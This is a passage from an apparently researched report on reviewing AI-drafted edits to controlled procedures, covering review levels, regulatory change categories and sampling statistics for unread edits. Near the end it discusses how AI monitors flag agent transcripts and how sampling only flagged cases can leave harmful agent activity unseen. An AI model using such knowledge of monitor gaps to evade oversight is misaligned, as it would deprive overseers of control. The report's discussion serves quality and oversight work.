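| Reviewers pay less attention | They catch a smaller share of known errors of the same difficulty, and unhurried checks of approved edits turn up more errors |
| The drafts contain fewer errors | They catch as many known errors as before, and unhurried checks turn up few |
| AI pre-review removes errors first | Comments fall mainly where pre-review runs, and its records show errors of the kind people used to report |
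| Edits are longer but more repetitive | Comments hold steady when the site compares edits of the same type and length |

The existing software studies can't settle whether reviewers pay less attention as changes multiply. The revert rate stayed flat at the company that He and colleagues studied, which is evidence against a collapse in quality, but reverts only reflect faults that somebody noticed. Chen and Stratton found more comments per pull request at their 655 firms, while the figures from open-source AI projects show fewer. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. On balance, the records show review spread across more material, but they don't show that reviewers in general have stopped looking.

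Review times can expose the most careless approvals. Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies of reading speed and put the average for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, so a reviewer who approves a 1,000-word rewrite after one minute can't have read it properly. A longer time is much weaker evidence of careful reading, because the document may have been open while the reviewer did something else.

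For controlled documents, the most useful of these tests is checking whether reviewers catch known errors, because a site can't wait for incidents to reveal that they are catching a smaller share. The site also needs to run this test before volume grows. If it first tests reviewers at 1,200 edits a month, it can learn how many errors they miss at that volume, but not how many they missed at 60.

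## Preparing edits and sorting them into review levels

Reviewers spend some of their time on work that someone else could do before an edit reaches them, and some on edits where an error would hardly matter. A site can save some of this time by setting rules for what must accompany an edit and by deciding how much review each edit needs.

### What the submitter should supply

The submitter is the person who puts an edit forward for review. If someone runs one instruction across a whole procedure library, that person is the submitter of every resulting edit, even though an AI system wrote them all.

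In the valve example, the reviewer gets an old sentence, a new sentence and the label "clarity". They then have to look up the tank's rating and find the other documents that mention the pressure. The submitter could do this before requesting a review.

| What the submitter supplies | What it would mean for the valve edit |
|---|---|
| One reason for the edit | "Shorter, active wording", which is no reason to change a pressure |
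| Editorial and technical changes as separate edits | A wording edit that keeps 2.0 bar, and a second edit for the pressure if anyone wants to change it |
| Old and new text in context | The whole filling sequence, with any warnings about the tank |
| A source for every changed value | The tank's data sheet, which gives a 6 bar rating and so rules out 20 bar |
| A list of affected documents | The alarm-response sheet and the training module that give the old pressure |

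The reason given for an edit has to explain why the text should change. "Improves clarity" fits almost any edit, but a reviewer can check a claim that operators keep misreading a step. Giving each edit a single reason also lets the reviewer reject one change without holding up another.

Separating editorial changes from technical ones probably helps reviewers most. If wording edits must leave every value unchanged, a reviewer who knows nothing about the tank can still reject one that changes a number.

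A source citation should give the document's name, revision and page. The submitter must have opened the document, because AI systems can cite documents that don't exist. Listing the affected documents also takes a person's knowledge, because a search for "V-12" will miss a training module that uses "the receiving-tank valve" instead.

Preparing 1,200 edits a month at five minutes each would take 100 hours. That is a lot of work, but the people who want the edits would do it, and it may persuade them to ask for fewer. The site can also return an incomplete submission in seconds, without reading the edit.

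### What software developers find helpful

Developers who review AI-written code want much the same things. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company where AI tools are widely available. About 640 respondents reported which measures they had used or seen and which two had helped most.

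| Measure | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context on what the author intended | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down what only experienced members know | 40% | 19% |
| A change must be ready before anyone requests a review | 41% | 15% |
| The system blocks changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
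| More people or hours go to review | 31% | 11% |
| Reviewers learn how the author made the change and how well they understand it | 18% | 10% |

The last column understates the value of some measures because those that few people have tried can't get many votes. Only 18% had seen a limit on size or complexity, but about three in five of those people put it in their top two, compared with about one in three of those who had seen extra people or hours.

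The survey collected opinions about these measures but, as Newman and colleagues acknowledge, did not test whether any of them helped reviewers find more errors. Reviewers may like self-review by authors partly because it reduces their own work. The response rate was 9%, and all respondents worked for the same company.

The demand for context clearly arises because authors cannot always explain their changes. Of the respondents who compared their experience with the time before AI drafting, 49% said this problem was now more common, and 26% said it was less common. Requiring a source for every value would stop some of these unexplained changes before review.

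A well-filled form is weaker evidence that the author understands the change when an AI system could have filled it in. Of the respondents, 47% said that descriptions lacking context had become less common and 20% said more common, perhaps because AI systems now write many of the descriptions. But developers in the interviews complained that AI-written descriptions often left out why the author had made the change. If a submitter lets the AI system fill in the form as well, the reviewer may get five complete answers that nobody has checked.

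### Approving one rule instead of 300 edits

Some edits, such as updating a department's name in 300 places, are so alike that submitting each one separately would waste time. Class approval lets the approver study the rule behind them once.

Google has long changed its software in this way, sometimes in millions of places. Wright's *Large-Scale Changes* gives the company's own account of the process. An engineer first writes a short proposal with the reason for the change, an estimate of how many pieces it will split into, and answers to likely questions. The owners of the affected component review the proposal, and then it goes to a group of about a dozen people who oversee all such changes.

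Once the group agrees, software generates the edits. A tool called Rosie splits them along the boundaries between projects, so that each piece can go into use or fail on its own. Google then runs every automated test that depends, even indirectly, on the files in each piece. Most pieces need fewer than a thousand tests.

For most mechanical changes, all the pieces go to one "global approver", who knows what the change should look like and how it might go wrong. The approver's tools approve each piece that matches the expected pattern, and the approver reads only the exceptions, such as a piece that conflicts with someone else's edit. Google now consults the code's local owners only when it needs their knowledge of the context, because they had come to trust the engineers behind these changes and often only skimmed the edits.

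The overseeing group also considers whether a change is worth making. It has rejected a proposal to convert British spelling to American throughout the code, and it may advise against fixing a common typo that people will soon make again. A site about to request 1,200 edits to make sentences clearer could use a similar group.

Wright reports that Google can process thousands of changes a day this way, but gives no error rate. The method also relies on automatic tests, which a procedure doesn't have. A site can therefore copy the method only where it can show that every instance follows the approved rule.

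Suppose "Maintenance Services" becomes "Site Engineering". The rule could be to replace the exact old name with the new one, change nothing else, and leave the titles of old records alone. Ordinary software can compare the text before and after and list every place that doesn't follow the rule. If it lists 12 of the 300, the approver might study the rule for an hour and read the 12 exceptions at four minutes each, which takes less than two hours. Reading all 300 at that pace would take 20 hours.

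An instruction to put every step into the active voice doesn't qualify, because it has no single correct result. "The valve should be closed" could become an order to the operator or to the supervisor, and software can't determine which is right.

A rule may be unsuitable even if software can check it. A program can confirm that every "should" has become "shall", but each replacement creates a new obligation that someone has to judge. Google's group rejected as dangerous a similar proposal to replace every use of one programming term with its modern equivalent. Updating the department's name could also cause errors. If the electricians moved to a different department in the reorganisation, "Call Maintenance Services before opening the panel" would still direct readers to the wrong department after the name was updated.

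The approver of the rule should also be someone other than the person who wants it. Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, lets the person who requests a large change approve it across the code, according to its *Chrome Large Scale Changes*. That may be acceptable for software with good tests, but in a document library it would remove the only independent check.

A drug maker could argue that its quality unit reviews every change by approving the rule and a complete, verified list of the places where it applies. Section 211.100 doesn't mention this method, so an inspector might disagree.

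### How a nuclear plant decides whether to ask the regulator

Each edit that doesn't fit a rule has to be assigned a review level individually. Nuclear operators and drug makers already sort their changes, but they do it to decide whether the regulator must agree first.

US nuclear plants sort changes into review levels under 10 CFR 50.59 (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*). The plant compares each change with its final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the analyses that show it is safe. NRC guidance sets out three stages: an applicability determination, screening and an evaluation.

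In the applicability determination, the plant checks whether 50.59 is the right rule. If another regulation has more specific criteria for the change, the plant uses those. The plant always needs an amendment from the NRC if the change requires new technical specifications, which are the operating limits attached to the licence.

During screening, the plant decides whether the edit counts as a "change" under the rule. An edit counts if it affects a function the equipment is designed to perform, how people perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. The safety report can include operators' actions and response times, so an edit to a procedure may count.

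A new step might require the operator to run a pump for thirty seconds before opening its outlet valve. If the safety analysis assumes that water flows within twenty seconds, the step affects a design function and needs evaluation under 50.59. Correcting the pump's name in the same procedure doesn't affect a design function, so that edit needs only the plant's internal approval.

In the evaluation, the plant considers eight criteria. It must get a licence amendment before making the change if the change would do any one of these things:

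- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the safety report covers
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
- make a new type of accident possible
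- make a malfunction with a new kind of result possible
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
- depart from the method of evaluation behind the plant's design or safety analysis

If the pump supplies emergency cooling, a ten-second delay could worsen the consequences of an accident. The plant would need the NRC's agreement if the delay made them more than minimally worse. Otherwise it could make the change itself, with a written evaluation explaining why no amendment was necessary. It must keep records of procedure changes for five years and send the NRC a summary of each evaluation at least every 24 months.

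The rule does not define "minimal", so the decision depends largely on engineering judgement. In July 2026, the NRC proposed an alternative in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. For the first two criteria, a plant could use calculated risk figures, such as the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core, to show that an increase was minimal. It would still have to maintain its safety margins and layers of protection. The proposal would also allow plants with an approved programme for checking their computer models to change some methods of evaluation without asking the NRC first.

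The NRC's chairman expected the commission to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Until then, the eight criteria apply in their current form.

### FDA's categories for approved drugs

Section 314.70 of the US drug rules covers changes to the conditions in a drug's approved application, including its specifications and manufacturing process. The firm must assess the effects of a change before distributing a drug made with it. The change's category depends on its potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency in ways that could affect the drug's safety or effectiveness.

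| Category | Potential for harm | When the firm may distribute the changed drug | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Substantial | After FDA approves the change | Raising an impurity limit |
| 30-day notice | Moderate | 30 days after FDA receives the notice, unless FDA objects | Loosening a limit to match an official drug standard |
| Immediate notice | Moderate | As soon as FDA receives the notice | Adding a test that gives more assurance of quality |
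| Annual report | Minimal | At once, with a description in the next annual report | Tightening an acceptance limit |

The firm proposes the category, but FDA can disagree. If the firm files a 30-day notice and FDA replies that the change needs prior approval, the firm has to wait for that approval. FDA can also reject a change after an immediate notice and order the firm to stop distributing the drug.

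These categories don't replace the firm's own review. The quality unit must approve a tighter limit before anyone uses it, even though FDA may not hear about it for months.

### Why consequence should set the level

Raising an impurity limit from 0.1% to 1.0% normally needs FDA's approval in advance, while lowering it from 0.1% to 0.05% can usually be reported in the annual report, even though each edit changes only one number. Both the nuclear and the drug rules set the review level by an edit's possible consequences, not its length.

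The author's reputation is also a poor guide to how closely a change needs review. Developers told Newman and colleagues that they used to review a change less closely if its author usually wrote working code. They now find it hard to tell how much of a change the author wrote or checked. One said every change needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's work.

The NRC and FDA rules classify the change that a firm intends to make, but a site's review levels also have to reflect what an error could cause. The submitter of the valve edit intended to change only the wording, so sorting by intention would have put it at the lowest level. The screener should instead consider what could happen if the edited passage were wrong. Any edit to a sentence containing a tank's pressure limit then gets the deepest review, even if it is labeled "clarity".

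This makes screening fairly mechanical. An edit is safety-relevant if an error in the passage could injure someone, cause the release of a harmful product or invalidate a safety analysis. Other technical edits go one level down, and all remaining edits are editorial. If the level is in doubt, the edit goes to the higher one.

### Sorting the invented site's 1,200 edits

Suppose that screening at the invented site gives this result.

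| Review level | Edits per month | Edits that a person reviews | Minutes for each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-relevant | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Other technical | 240 | 240 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Editorial | 900 | 150 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 1,200 | 450 | | 100 |

The reviews take 100 of the site's 120 hours, so utilisation is 83%. Without sorting, an adequate review of every edit would have taken 1,200 hours.

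However, sorting doesn't reduce the total number of escaped errors. In the next table, the earlier 2% error rate and detection curve apply to every level.

| Review level | Escaped errors per month with six minutes for every edit | Escaped errors per month after sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-relevant | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Other technical | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Editorial | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Total | 19.6 | 21.5 |

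Sorting lets about two more errors through each month, but it cuts safety-relevant errors from about one a month to one every six months. If the sorting is correct, the extra errors are minor, such as a misspelt department name. Most sites would accept that tradeoff.

The 7.5 minutes for other technical edits are harder to defend, because on the assumed curve reviewers find only 22% of the errors in that time. They may do much better if the submitter has supplied the source of each value, since checking a number against an open page is quick. But the site would have to measure this, and it should give a longer review to any kind of edit that reviewers often get wrong.

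The 100 hours also exclude screening. At one minute per edit, screening 1,200 edits takes 20 hours, which brings utilisation to 100%, and at that level the queue never reaches a stable length. The site would need software to do part of the screening, qualified people from outside the review team, or fewer edits. Even without screening, 20 more safety-relevant edits than forecast would use up the same spare time, because each takes an hour.

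The other 750 editorial edits take effect without anyone reading them, based only on the results of checking the 150 sampled ones. A drug maker can't do this with production procedures. Reading all 900 editorial edits for two minutes each would take 30 hours instead of 10 and bring the total to 120 hours, with no time for screening. The drug maker would have to put many of these edits through class approval, if its quality unit accepts that method, or limit how many people can submit.

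### How sorting goes wrong

The valve edit is an example of a technical edit labelled editorial. If 9 of the 900 edits at the editorial level were actually technical, the sample would miss seven or eight of them on average, and those would take effect unread. The clearest sign of mislabelling is that a reviewer has to raise the level of a sampled edit. Other signs are changes to a number, a unit, "not" or "shall" in an edit that the submitter said would only improve the wording.

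Finding an error in one edit should raise the review level of every edit from the same instruction, since whatever caused that error has probably caused others. It also helps to let anyone raise an edit's level but allow only the approver to lower it.

Trained people make this kind of mistake too. The NRC says it adopted the present version of 50.59 because plants had been inconsistent in applying the earlier criteria for deciding which changes needed prior approval. Detailed criteria can reduce such disagreements, but sorting edits correctly still requires knowledge of the system. A developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written repair that fixed the reported problem but introduced a fault in how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after the change had gone in.

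Splitting a large change into separate edits can also result in too low a review level. Suppose a plant replaces a manual pressure check with an automatic alarm. One edit deletes the manual check, another adds the alarm to the response sheet, and a third makes a different operator responsible for responding. A reviewer who sees only the deletion may accept it as the removal of a duplicate, but deleting the check is dangerous if the alarm isn't working yet.

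A cluster of edits to one system with the same purpose, or many edits just below a size limit, is the sign that someone may have split a change to avoid a higher level of review. Splitting isn't suspicious in itself, because small changes are easier to review and a size limit forces people to make them. Setting the level for the whole change before anyone divides it addresses the problem, much as Google's group considers a proposal before Rosie splits it. Similarly, FDA's guidance on approved drugs recommends that when related changes fall into different categories, the most restrictive one should apply to all of them.

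Edits that are harmless individually can also be harmful together, even if nobody planned them as one change. For example, an AI system might replace "isolation valve" with "shut-off valve" in a procedure in March because the new term is plainer. In May, it might replace "stop valve" with "shut-off valve" in the same procedure for the same reason. Each edit is correct on its own, but the procedure now uses the same name for two different valves.

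Small increases in risk can build up in the same way. Under 50.59 (eCFR), a plant compares each change with its safety report, counting changes made since the report's last update as already part of it. If ten successive changes each made an accident 5% more frequent, and the plant judged each increase minimal, the accident would end up 63% more frequent. The NRC could notice this from the plant's regular report, but only after the changes have taken effect.

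A site can find this problem by comparing the current text with the last revision that someone read in full, instead of with the text before the latest edit. It should then assign a review level to the whole difference as if it were one edit. Paducah's limit on separate changes forces someone to consider the accumulated changes together, and a site with heavy AI drafting needs such a limit even more.

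The last failure is letting the AI system set the review level of its own edits. If the system misreads 2.0 bar as 20 bar, it won't detect that it changed a value, so it will label the edit editorial. The label is therefore most likely to be wrong on the edits where the reviewer needs it to be accurate. Prompting the system to be careful about levels may help with some edits, but not with an error it hasn't detected.

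Some developers already use AI to help prioritize what they review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 25% of those who answered questions about using AI in review used it to rank the changes within a pull request, and 13% used it to rank pull requests. This is less risky when a separate system from the one that wrote the change does the ranking, and when people still read the lowest-ranked items.

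A site should suspect this failure if the final level almost always matches the one the AI system proposed. Another sign is a jump in the share of edits labeled editorial after a software update, even though people are requesting the same kinds of work. A named person or a fixed rule can set the level based on the passage the edit changes, and the drafting system's label can then raise that level but never lower it. The site should record the proposed level, the final level and who made the decision, so that an auditor can see how often the two levels differ.

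## Reviewing a sample instead of every edit

At the invented site, reviewers read 150 of the 900 editorial edits each month, and the other 750 take effect unread. If all 150 are fine, that is also evidence about the 750, but weaker evidence than most people would expect.

The evidence also depends on random sampling, which gives every edit the same chance of selection. Software can number the edits and draw 150 of the numbers at random. A reviewer who picks edits here and there isn't sampling randomly, even with no preference in mind. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), an international standard for inspectors who check plant shipments for pests, calls this haphazard sampling. It warns that unconscious bias may affect the selection, so nobody can know how well the sample represents the rest.

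### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a share p of the edits in a large batch is wrong. The chance that one randomly drawn edit is right is 1 − p, and the chance that n edits are all right is (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

chance of drawing at least one wrong edit = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 9 of the 900 edits are technical edits labeled as editorial, p is 1%, and the formula gives a 78% chance that a sample of 150 includes at least one of them. This is slightly low because the formula applies to an unlimited batch. In a real batch, each correct edit the reviewer draws slightly raises the share of wrong ones among those left. The exact calculation for 900 edits gives about 81%, so the sample would miss all nine in almost one month out of five.

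The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample. The usual choice is the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

95% upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If all 150 sampled edits are clean, the limit is 2%, or 18 of the 900. The exact calculation for a batch of this size lowers it to about 16.

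The limit of 16 means that if 17 or more edits were wrong, a sample with no errors would turn up less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that 16 edits are probably wrong. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule as pessimistic and warns that combining several limits compounds the pessimism. A site that added up the limits for ten kinds of document would get an alarming total that is a poor guide to its actual errors.

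Demonstrating a low error rate takes a very large sample. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 reviewed edits with no errors, and the batch has only 900. One wrong edit in 900 is already 0.11%, so the site would have to show that none were wrong. It could instead combine error-free samples from 20 months, but only if the AI system, the instructions and the submitters stayed much the same throughout.

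### Errors that reviewers draw but don't recognise

These limits assume a reviewer who reads a wrong edit recognises it. If reviewers recognise only 60% of errors, which the site can measure with seeded errors, then reading 150 edits gives about as much evidence as reading 90 perfectly. The upper limit rises from 2% to 3 ÷ 90, or about 3.3%, which is 30 edits in the batch. IPPC makes the same correction for plant inspectors and tells them not to assume they notice every pest.

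The next table gives the chance that all 150 sampled edits appear correct.

| Wrong edits among the 900 | If reviewers recognise every wrong edit they read | If they recognise 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 90% |
| 3 | 58% | 73% |
| 9 | 19% | 39% |
| 18 | 4% | 15% |
| 30 | Under 1% | 4% |

A quick reading may catch fewer than 60% of errors. Under the detection curve assumed earlier, a four-minute review catches only about one error in eight, so a clean sample of 150 would be compatible with an error rate of up to 16%. A changed number in a "clarity" edit should be easier to notice than the curve implies, but the site needs to measure the detection rate before it quotes any limit.

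Sampling also removes few errors by itself, because wrong edits outside the sample take effect unless the site acts on what it found.

### Choosing which edits to read

According to IPPC's tables, a batch of 900 needs a sample of 137 for a 95% chance of catching at least one error if 2% of the units are bad, and a sample of 254 if 1% are. Reviewing 254 edits at four minutes each would take the site 17 hours instead of 10.

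For large batches, the number of edits that must be read barely depends on batch size. At the 2% rate, it rises only from 137 in a batch of 900 to 149 in a batch of 200,000. A small batch needs a much larger share read, such as 78 edits out of 100. A rule such as "read one edit in six" therefore gives uneven protection. The sample has a 96% chance of including at least one wrong edit in a batch of 900 with 18 wrong, but only a 31% chance in a batch of 90 with two wrong.

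For a simple random sample, the site draws from all 900 edits together. For a stratified sample, it divides the edits into groups and draws from each. A natural way to group AI-proposed edits is by the instruction that produced them. If an instruction produced only five edits, a simple random sample of 150 has a 40% chance of including none of them, whereas a stratified sample can include at least one edit from every instruction.

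If the site samples some groups more heavily than others, it has to weight the results by group size. Suppose one group has 800 edits with 1% wrong and another has 100 edits with 10% wrong. A reviewer who read 75 from each would find about 5.5% of the sample wrong, although the rate for the whole batch is 2%.

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested how to divide a sample among groups, using AI models' answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by the models' stated confidence. That confidence was often badly inflated, but the estimates were still valid because the researchers drew answers at random within each group and weighted the groups by size.

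With 200 checked answers from GPT-5.5, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when the researchers took equal numbers from every group, and 2.46 points when they took numbers in proportion to group size. Most of that improvement comes from abandoning a poor design, since a simple random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points by the standard formula. A site that finds grouping difficult therefore wouldn't lose much precision by using a simple random sample.

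The site can also choose between a fixed sample and a sequential one. For a fixed sample, it decides in advance to review 150 edits, and reviewers read them all. In sequential sampling, reviewers read a few edits at a time and, after each group, accept the batch, reject it or continue, which can save work when a batch is clearly good or clearly bad. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* covers data and records as well as goods, but its plans are based on the assumption that errors occur randomly and independently, which is doubtful when a single instruction can produce forty wrong edits.

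Sequential plans are also unnecessary if the site tolerates no errors in the sample, because the sample fails at the first error and the reviewer can stop. If 18 of the 900 edits are wrong and the reviewer recognises each one, they will find the first after about 47 edits on average. Stopping there saves more than six hours but gives the site only a rough estimate of the error rate.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole batch

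Manufacturers use an acceptance plan to decide whether to accept a batch. The plan sets the sample size and the largest number of errors they will tolerate in the sample. In ISO 2859-1, the best-known system, users first choose an acceptance quality limit, roughly the worst average error rate they would tolerate over a long series of batches.

The third edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) uses switching rules to adjust the amount of inspection. Inspection becomes stricter when quality falls and can become lighter when quality is consistently good. The new edition adds the option of switching to skipping randomly chosen batches, with guidance on which producers and products should qualify.

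The 1999 edition covered data, records and administrative procedures, so using such a plan for documents is plausible. According to BIS's *Sampling procedure for inspection by attributes* (2000), the Indian version of that edition, rejecting whole batches is meant to put "economic and psychological pressure" on the supplier. The invented site would benefit from some of that pressure. Someone who runs one instruction across 400 procedures faces almost none of the consequences of a bad edit, but would have a reason to check the results if one bad edit could get all 900 sent back.

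The system also fits AI-proposed edits less well because ISO intends the standard for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one production process. A new instruction or a new version of the AI model is arguably a new process. A good record before the change would then be a poor reason to inspect less after it. For a batch that isn't part of a series, BIS strongly advises users to consult the plan's operating characteristic curve, which gives the chance of accepting a batch at each error rate. The table of clean samples above contains five points on such a curve.

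A zero-acceptance plan accepts the batch only if the sample contains no errors. This is the easiest kind of plan to defend for controlled documents, because a site that found a changed pressure limit in a sample of 150 "editorial" edits would struggle to explain why it put the other 750 into force.

However, a zero-acceptance plan rejects many fairly good batches. If only three of the 900 edits were wrong, the site would reject the batch 42% of the time. If 2% were wrong and reviewers recognised every error they read, the site would reject 96% of batches. At that error rate, the plan would mainly show that the site needs to fix its drafting.

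ISO's *Combined accept-zero sampling systems and process control procedures for product acceptance* (2017) describes sampling inspection by itself as a potentially inefficient way to demonstrate conformance. It favors having suppliers prevent errors, with sampling used to check their controls or as a stopgap until those controls exist.

The site should write down what happens after an error before anyone draws the sample, because people will later be tempted to correct the one bad edit and release the rest. One workable rule is:

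- The whole batch stays out of force and goes back to the submitter.
- The submitter finds the cause and withdraws every edit it could have affected.
- A resubmitted batch gets a larger sample, such as 254 instead of 150.

Reading the remaining 750 edits instead would take 50 hours, and the site has at most 20 to spare. The rule also needs a definition of an error that includes a changed instruction, value or obligation but excludes a missing comma, which shouldn't be enough to send back 900 edits.

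Drawing a second sample from the same unchanged batch undermines the check because it gives a faulty batch another chance to pass. If nine edits are wrong and reviewers recognise every wrong edit they read, the batch has a 19% chance of passing on one sample. If the site allows up to three samples and accepts the batch as soon as one is clean, the chance rises to 47%. The IPPC calls repeating a sample to get a different result unacceptable, and permits it only for specific technical reasons, such as a mistake in the sampling method.

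### How lawyers sample discarded documents

Lawyers have a well-developed practice for checking documents that nobody read. In US civil lawsuits, each side may have to hand over relevant documents from collections that can run to millions of pages. Software sorts the collection, and lawyers may never read most of what it classes as irrelevant. To estimate how much the software missed, they read a random sample of the documents it rejected. The share of the sample that turns out to be relevant is called the elusion rate.

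The site's 900 edits classed as editorial correspond to the discarded documents, and a technical edit among them corresponds to a document that the sorting missed.

A review can miss many relevant documents even when its elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, is low. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives an example of 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them relevant. The software selects 8,500 and discards 491,500. Lawyers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find ten relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.67%. At that rate, the full discarded set contains about 3,290 relevant documents, almost a third of all the relevant ones. Because the sample contains so few relevant documents, the estimate is imprecise, and the review may have found anywhere from 41% to 83% of the relevant documents.

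The invented site can make the same calculation for its safety-relevant edits, of which screening catches 60 a month. After a clean sample of 150, up to 16 more could remain among the 900 editorial edits, again assuming reviewers recognise every one they read. In that worst case, screening would have missed 16 of 76 safety-relevant edits, or 21%. A manager told only that "fewer than 2% of editorial edits are mislabelled" would not know that screening could be missing this many.

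Sampling only the discarded documents can also overestimate the share of relevant documents found, because reviewers make mistakes with the documents they do read. *The elusion illusion and the AI revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in this work, points out this weakness and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already classed as relevant or irrelevant. For the site, that means including in the sample some of the 300 edits that went to the higher levels.

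Ahmadia and colleagues also advise that people who read the sample shouldn't know how the first review classified each document. A reader who knows an edit was labeled editorial will expect it to be harmless. The site could remove the labels and mix in some technical edits. After the blind reading, the same people look at the original classifications, reconsider any disagreements, and log every answer they change.

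The result is still only as reliable as the person reading the sample. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of relevant documents. *Gen AI TAR*, a commentary on a newer study of AI document review, objects that the study measured everything against one expert's reading of 1,000 documents, which counted as correct by definition. At the invented site, having two people read the first few samples independently would show how often a single reader is wrong.

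*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* has five authors, three of whom work for Relativity, which sells review software, so they have an interest in courts accepting this method. The arithmetic is easy to check, though. Courts can tolerate some misses because the rules require a reasonable search rather than a perfect one, and a lawsuit can usually go ahead despite a few missing emails. That tolerance doesn't carry over to a plant, where an operator can't reasonably be asked to accept a few wrong pressure limits.

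### Using AI ratings to reduce the sample

Some recent research tries to reduce human review by having an AI model rate every item and people rate only some of them, then using the human ratings to correct the AI ratings. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates that a study that would otherwise need 200 human ratings needs only 65 if an AI model rates 2,000 items and predicts the human ratings well, with an R² of 0.70. (An R² of 0 means no predictive value, and 1 means perfect prediction.) At an R² of 0.70, more AI ratings can't bring the number below 60.

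Kim also considers reading more items of the kinds where the AI model predicts human ratings poorly. In her examples, this reduces the number of human ratings needed by at most 12.9%, and by barely 2% when the model's performance varies less between kinds.

These savings depend on a reliable estimate of R² from a pilot study, and on human ratings being correct. Rare errors make a high R² hard to achieve. If 2% of edits are wrong, an AI checker that flags 80% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones would have an R² of only about 0.35. Kim's formula would require about 135 human ratings with that checker, instead of 65.

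The method can take more human work than it saves, because people first have to find out how often the AI judge is wrong. Choi and colleagues compared it with simple random checking in 56 pairings of a model that answered questions and a model that judged the answers. The method saved human work in only six pairings, and in none on a second set of questions that included images.

Their comparison also left out the work of finding enough wrong answers to test the judge on. At a 2% error rate, a site would have to read about 1,000 edits to collect 20 wrong ones. A site with controlled documents needs to show that errors are very rare, but both papers are more useful for estimating an average score.

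In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested AI tools on six document-heavy tasks from financial services. He concluded that people must review all the output of a tool that doesn't indicate its confidence, because they have no basis for choosing what to check. That is fair if the aim is to find every wrong output. Without that indication, reviewers can still use a random sample to estimate how many outputs are wrong, but they won't know which of the unchecked ones are.

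### When a sample gives false assurance

Sampling is a poor way to catch rare errors with severe results. If one of the 900 edits wrongly changes a tank's pressure limit, a sample of 150 will miss it five times out of six. This is why the site's reviewers read every safety-relevant edit.

When the site samples whole documents for convenience, it is more likely to miss every error if the errors are clustered. Suppose it reads all the edits in 67 of its 400 procedures, about one in six. It has an 81% chance of finding at least one of nine wrong edits if they are in nine different procedures, but only a 17% chance if all nine are in the same procedure. If it instead draws one in six individual edits at random, the chance is 81% however the errors are distributed.

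A clean sample from an earlier month doesn't help when the cause of the errors is new. If a faulty instruction first runs in April, the March sample can't contain its errors. But if the site records which instruction produced each edit, it can withdraw all of that instruction's edits the same day a reviewer finds one of the errors.

A sample chosen by the submitter is no evidence about the rest of the batch, because the submitter can pick the edits that look best. This can happen without dishonesty, since someone asked for "a few typical examples" will naturally leave out the odd ones. The site should draw the sample itself after receiving the final batch, and record how it did so.

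Reviewing only the riskiest edits can also mislead reviewers about the errors in the rest. IPPC accepts targeted selection for finding pests, but not for estimating how many there are. In a pilot reported in *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), an AI model helped choose 40 of 200 items for review. The selection included every item with an altered number but none with a distorted scope, such as an overly broad claim. Reviewers who read only the selected items would have seen no scope errors and could have concluded that there were none.

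*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) uses an invented conference to show how little people learn from checking only what AI selects. AI reviewers recommend 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of those. The AI reviewers may have found all the good papers, if none of the other 800 are good, or only 13% of them, if all 800 are. A fourth AI reviewer wouldn't settle the question. Experts would have to review a random sample of the 800, and the proposed sample of 192 would use nearly all of the 200 reviews left in the conference's budget.

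AI developers use this kind of selection to oversee their own AI agents. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Even if those 50 were a random sample of the flagged transcripts and all were harmless, up to 6% of the flagged transcripts, or 6,000 a week, could still be harmful. Reading the most worrying cases is a sensible use of limited time, but a company also needs a separate random sample that includes unflagged transcripts to find out what its monitors miss.

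Some rules require review of each change, as US rules do for drug production procedures. Under those rules, finding no errors in the sample wouldn't make the 750 unread edits compliant, even on the risk-based reading of approval.

### Sampling after approval

A drug maker can still sample edits that its reviewers have already approved. Every edit gets its normal review first, and then a second person with plenty of time rereads a random selection. This second reading helps the company estimate how many errors its reviewers miss, which it can't learn from the errors they report.

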